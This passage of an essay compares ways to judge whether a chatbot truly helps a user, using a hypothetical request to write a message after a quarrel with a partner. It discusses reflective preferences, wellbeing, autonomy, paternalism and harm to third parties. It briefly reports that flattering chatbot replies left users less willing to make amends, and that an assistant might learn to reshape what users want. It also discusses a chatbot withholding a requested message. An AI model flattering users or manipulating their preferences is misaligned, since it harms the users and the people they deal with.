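| Glad a week later about how they handled the quarrel | 50% | 65% |
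| Average life satisfaction after three months (0 to 10) | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Felt that the message expressed what they meant | 55% | 75% |

Each chatbot does better than the other on two outcomes, and they tie on life satisfaction. More participants would make each number more precise, but wouldn't settle which outcome matters most.

### Five standards for one message

Ruth's choice at the time is the easiest standard to apply and interferes with her least. She asked for a message, liked it and sent it. But she was angry and didn't yet know how Tom would react.

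An evaluator could instead go by what Ruth would endorse on reflection. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) discusses this idea as aligning AI with informed preferences, the ones a person would have if they knew more or thought harder. In practice, researchers would have to ask Ruth later, and her answer could depend on the day or on luck. If Tom had laughed at the message and come home with flowers, she might not have regretted it, although she would have taken the same risk.

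The message achieved Ruth's stated goal, because Tom apologised. Judging it by that goal is close to OpenAI's aim of helping people do what they came to do. But it is hard to decide which goal to write down. Ruth asked for an apology, perhaps because she wants Tom to be more considerate, and a threat may not achieve that.

Wellbeing covers more of her life. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson and colleagues) defines it by how well a person's life goes over the longer term, rather than by their mood at the time. For comparing groups in a study, it suggests established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) divides wellbeing into cognitive capacity, social health, emotional wellbeing, and identity and agency. These parts can conflict. The message may calm Ruth tonight,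 but if she asks for one after every quarrel, she gets less practice at settling quarrels herself. Effects can also change over time. If the relationship is bad, a message that ends it could make her miserable for a month but better off for years.

The last standard is autonomy, which in Sharma and colleagues' version means that people see their situation accurately and act on their own values. Letting a chatbot write the message doesn't necessarily reduce Ruth's autonomy. Sharma and colleagues point out that people who rely on GPS may lose the ability to navigate by the stars without being any less empowered. But if Ruth values honesty and the threat was a bluff, she acted against her values even though she sent the message herself. Autonomy and wellbeing can also diverge. She might calmly decide to leave Tom, tell him so in words she means, and then be lonely for a year.

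### An impulsive self and a considered self

One reason to prefer the reflective standard is that people often do things they don't want to do. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who keeps eating potato chips while hoping the host will move the bowl. It mathematically models a person scrolling through posts or videos as having an impulsive self and a considered self.

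After each item, the considered self wants to continue with probability $q$, and otherwise it is finished. Until then, each item is worth $\bar{v}$ to it on average, and the time each item takes would be worth $W$ elsewhere. The impulsive self reacts faster. With probability $p$, an item tempts it, and the person moves on to the next item even if the considered self would rather stop. The expected number of items viewed, $T$, and the expected net benefit to the considered self, $S$, are

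$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\qquad S = \frac{\bar{v}-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The first term in each formula covers the items the considered self wanted, and the second covers the extra ones, each of which wastes $W$. If $S$ would be negative, the person stays away altogether. With $\bar{v}$ at 2 and $W$ at 1, the results are:

| Content | $q$ | $p$ | Items viewed | Net benefit |
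|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Stays interesting for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| More tempting | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| As tempting as the person will put up with | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |

Use rises from five items to eight in both the second and third rows, so a company that counts items can't tell that the person gains in one case and loses in the other. Return visits don't distinguish the cases either, because in this model the person keeps coming back as long as the benefit is above zero. If the company keeps making its content more tempting, use rises until the benefit reaches zero, and then the person abruptly quits.

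Temptation isn't always harmful. If tempting content is also more valuable, so that $\bar{v}$ rises by 0.8 times $p$, the benefit peaks at 6 when $p$ is 0.5. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore advise companies to learn what kind of content they have, using small amounts of data beyond ordinary behaviour.

The model is about feeds, but a chatbot's logs can be just as ambiguous. If Ruth asks for six more messages that evening, the log doesn't show whether the chatbot is helping her or prolonging a quarrel she would rather drop.

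Kleinberg and colleagues assume in their model that a person's considered preferences are her actual ones, so the model does not prove that those preferences should override her impulses. The assumption is convincing for potato chips, but less so for a person who always talks herself out of complaining. She may need to be angry before she tells her partner what is wrong.

### The case against aiming at preferences

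Tan and colleagues argue that a general-purpose assistant shouldn't aim to satisfy preferences, even considered ones. In their view, people construct preferences in particular situations from their values and reasons. Ruth may want a cold message because she wants respect, and a different message might serve that value better.

Preferences also change, and not always because the person has become better informed. Someone may adopt a new way of life, or get used to bad conditions and stop wanting anything better. It is then unclear whether an assistant should satisfy the earlier preferences or the later ones. If it aims to satisfy whatever the person wants at the time, it may learn to change what they want into something easier to provide.

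Tan and colleagues accept reward models for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people can usually weigh cost against quality. They also think developers misdescribe RLHF. Raters mostly judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, not whether it is good for their own lives. Their ratings are evidence of how well an answer meets a standard that somebody else chose.

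One proposal is to align each AI system with standards that suit its role. A good assistant would admit that it doesn't know exactly what the user wants and help them make an informed choice. It might give the user's lasting values priority over their immediate request. If the user wanted to hurt someone out of anger, the assistant might try to talk them out of it.

### Is it paternalism?

Ruth is an adult who asked for a message, not for counselling. If a chatbot withholds the message for her own good, it is being paternalistic. The company behind it would also be applying its own idea of a good relationship to all its users, even though standards of wellbeing vary between cultures, as Denton and colleagues acknowledge. Sharma and colleagues warn that even a well-meaning AI can disempower people by substituting its values for theirs.

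Somebody would also have to define what makes an assistant good. Tan and colleagues want everyone with a stake to negotiate the standards, but they may find it hard to agree on how an assistant should handle a couple's quarrel. *Positive Alignment* (2026) lists individuals, communities, AI companies and democratic institutions as possible authorities on what it means to flourish, but does not choose between them. It also raises the problem of who is accountable when a system designed to improve people's lives fails.

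The charge of paternalism is much stronger against a refusal than against a question, because a refusal takes away an option, while asking Ruth what she hopes Tom will do delays her by a few seconds. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes that chatbots act as fiduciaries, who, like trustees, have a duty to put someone else's interests first. A fiduciary chatbot would give advice and leave the decision to the user.

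Doing whatever the user asks isn't neutral either, since a developer who makes this the default has also decided what counts as help. But if the chatbot writes the message and it goes badly, Ruth at least made the decision, whereas if it wrongly talks her out of leaving Tom, it has replaced her judgement with its own in a decision that was hers to make. This is a good reason to let her have the final say, but not a reason to keep quiet about the risks.

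Anderson and colleagues propose leaving the usual chatbot as it is and adding an optional wellbeing mode. Users would pick a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. The chatbot would explain any disagreement by referring to the user's own goals or to evidence, and the user could overrule it. Anderson and colleagues admit that defaults and labels would still steer people.

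The two-selves model suggests another problem. Ruth might choose the coach on a calm Sunday and switch to the concierge on the night of the quarrel. If switching is easy, her impulsive self decides, but if it is hard, the company is holding her to a choice she no longer wants.

### Helping people work out what they want

Ruth may not yet know what she wants to say. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) argues that assistants should help people construct preferences as well as ask about them. Its setting is shopping, where people can usually state a price limit when asked, but may need examples before choosing a style and an explanation before choosing between viscose and lyocell.

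In one study, researchers asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater. Every participant requested examples or an explanation for at least one feature. Participants then stated a preference in 85% of the cases where they had asked for examples and 75% of the cases where they had asked for an explanation. This shows that the help let them answer, but not that their answers were stable or that they would have liked the sweater.

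Saracay and colleagues also tested five leading models with simulated shoppers who began with few preferences. Each shopper had a target item, and the model succeeded if the shopper picked that item from a final list of five. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it received all the preferences at the start, but when it had to help the shopper develop them over five turns, the shopper picked the right item only 27.6% of the time. No model did better than 56% on any type of product.

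A chatbot could help Ruth in a similar way by showing her a blunt draft, a conciliatory one and a funny one. She might realise from her reactions that she wants Tom to know she was hurt but doesn't want to punish him. But the simulated shoppers had a fixed target that the researchers could check, whereas there is no correct message for Ruth. The drafts could influence what she wants as well as help her recognise it, so evaluating this kind of help still requires a standard for what a good preference is.

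### Effects on other people

All five standards so far concern Ruth but not Tom, who has to read the message. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments on personal conflicts, flattering replies pleased users but made them less willing to make amends, which suggests that leaving Tom out matters.

One way to include Tom is to add up everyone's benefit. Tan and colleagues describe a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. It assumes that everyone, including the AI, follows the standard axioms of rational choice, that people share the same beliefs, and that the AI prefers any outcome that everybody prefers. The AI's measure of value, $U$, must then be a weighted sum of each person's:

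$$U = w_1U_1 + w_2U_2 + \dots + w_nU_n$$

The theorem doesn't fix the weights, although Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal. If the message is worth 2 to Ruth and −3 to Tom, equal weights give −1, so the chatbot shouldn't write it. If Tom counts for less than two thirds as much as Ruth, the total is positive. Tan and colleagues object that comparing one person's benefit with another's needs a moral justification that the mathematics can't provide.

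Some people prefer rules that everyone affected could agree on. One such rule might be that a chatbot doesn't write threats, however much the sender would benefit. But a rule against upsetting the recipient would go too far, because people are entitled to send an honest message ending a relationship, even though it could hurt the recipient badly.

Whichever rule a developer chooses, it can't learn how often that rule fails by asking only users about their outcomes. A trial of relationship advice, for example, would need to recruit couples and ask both partners.

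### Averages that hide harm

An assistant can also help most users while harming a few. Suppose a chatbot that writes blunt messages leaves 95 of every 100 users 1 point better off on some scale of benefit. The other five have violent partners and end up 10 points worse off. The average gain is 0.45 points (0.95 − 0.5), so the chatbot looks beneficial.

A simple average counts a point lost by someone in danger the same as a point gained by someone who is safe. A prioritarian rule gives more weight to people who are worse off, and the chatbot here fails under that rule if their points count more than 1.9 times as much as other people's. A stricter rule would reject any version that seriously harms anyone. Tan and colleagues make a similar argument about ratings of harmful content. If most raters don't notice a kind of discrimination, a majority vote will approve it, so Tan and colleagues suggest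 giving more say to the people it affects, who also tend to know more about it.

A trial can compare groups but can't identify the individuals who were harmed, so researchers first need to know which groups to check for harm. With 1,000 people in each arm, about 50 would have violent partners, and some of those people might not tell the researchers.

### Several outcomes, or a choice of outcome

Reporting several outcomes, with separate results for important groups, at least makes the value judgement visible. If one chatbot does at least as well as another on every outcome for every group, and better on some, people can agree that it is better by those measures without agreeing on how to weigh them. When the results conflict, as they do in Ruth's case, readers can apply their own priorities.

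A developer who trains a single model still has to decide how heavily to weigh regret against immediate satisfaction. Anderson and colleagues would let these weights vary with the situation and the role the user has chosen, and would have companies disclose what each mode optimises for. Disclosure would let outsiders criticise the weights, but it wouldn't show which weights are right, and effects that nobody measures would get no weight.

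Letting users choose their own outcome allows for differences in values. After a quarrel, one person may want to get better at standing up for themselves, while another may mainly want peace at home. But that choice is also a preference, formed at a particular moment with limited information. Anyone who never opens the settings gets the company's default, and Tom has no say in which mode Ruth uses to write to him.
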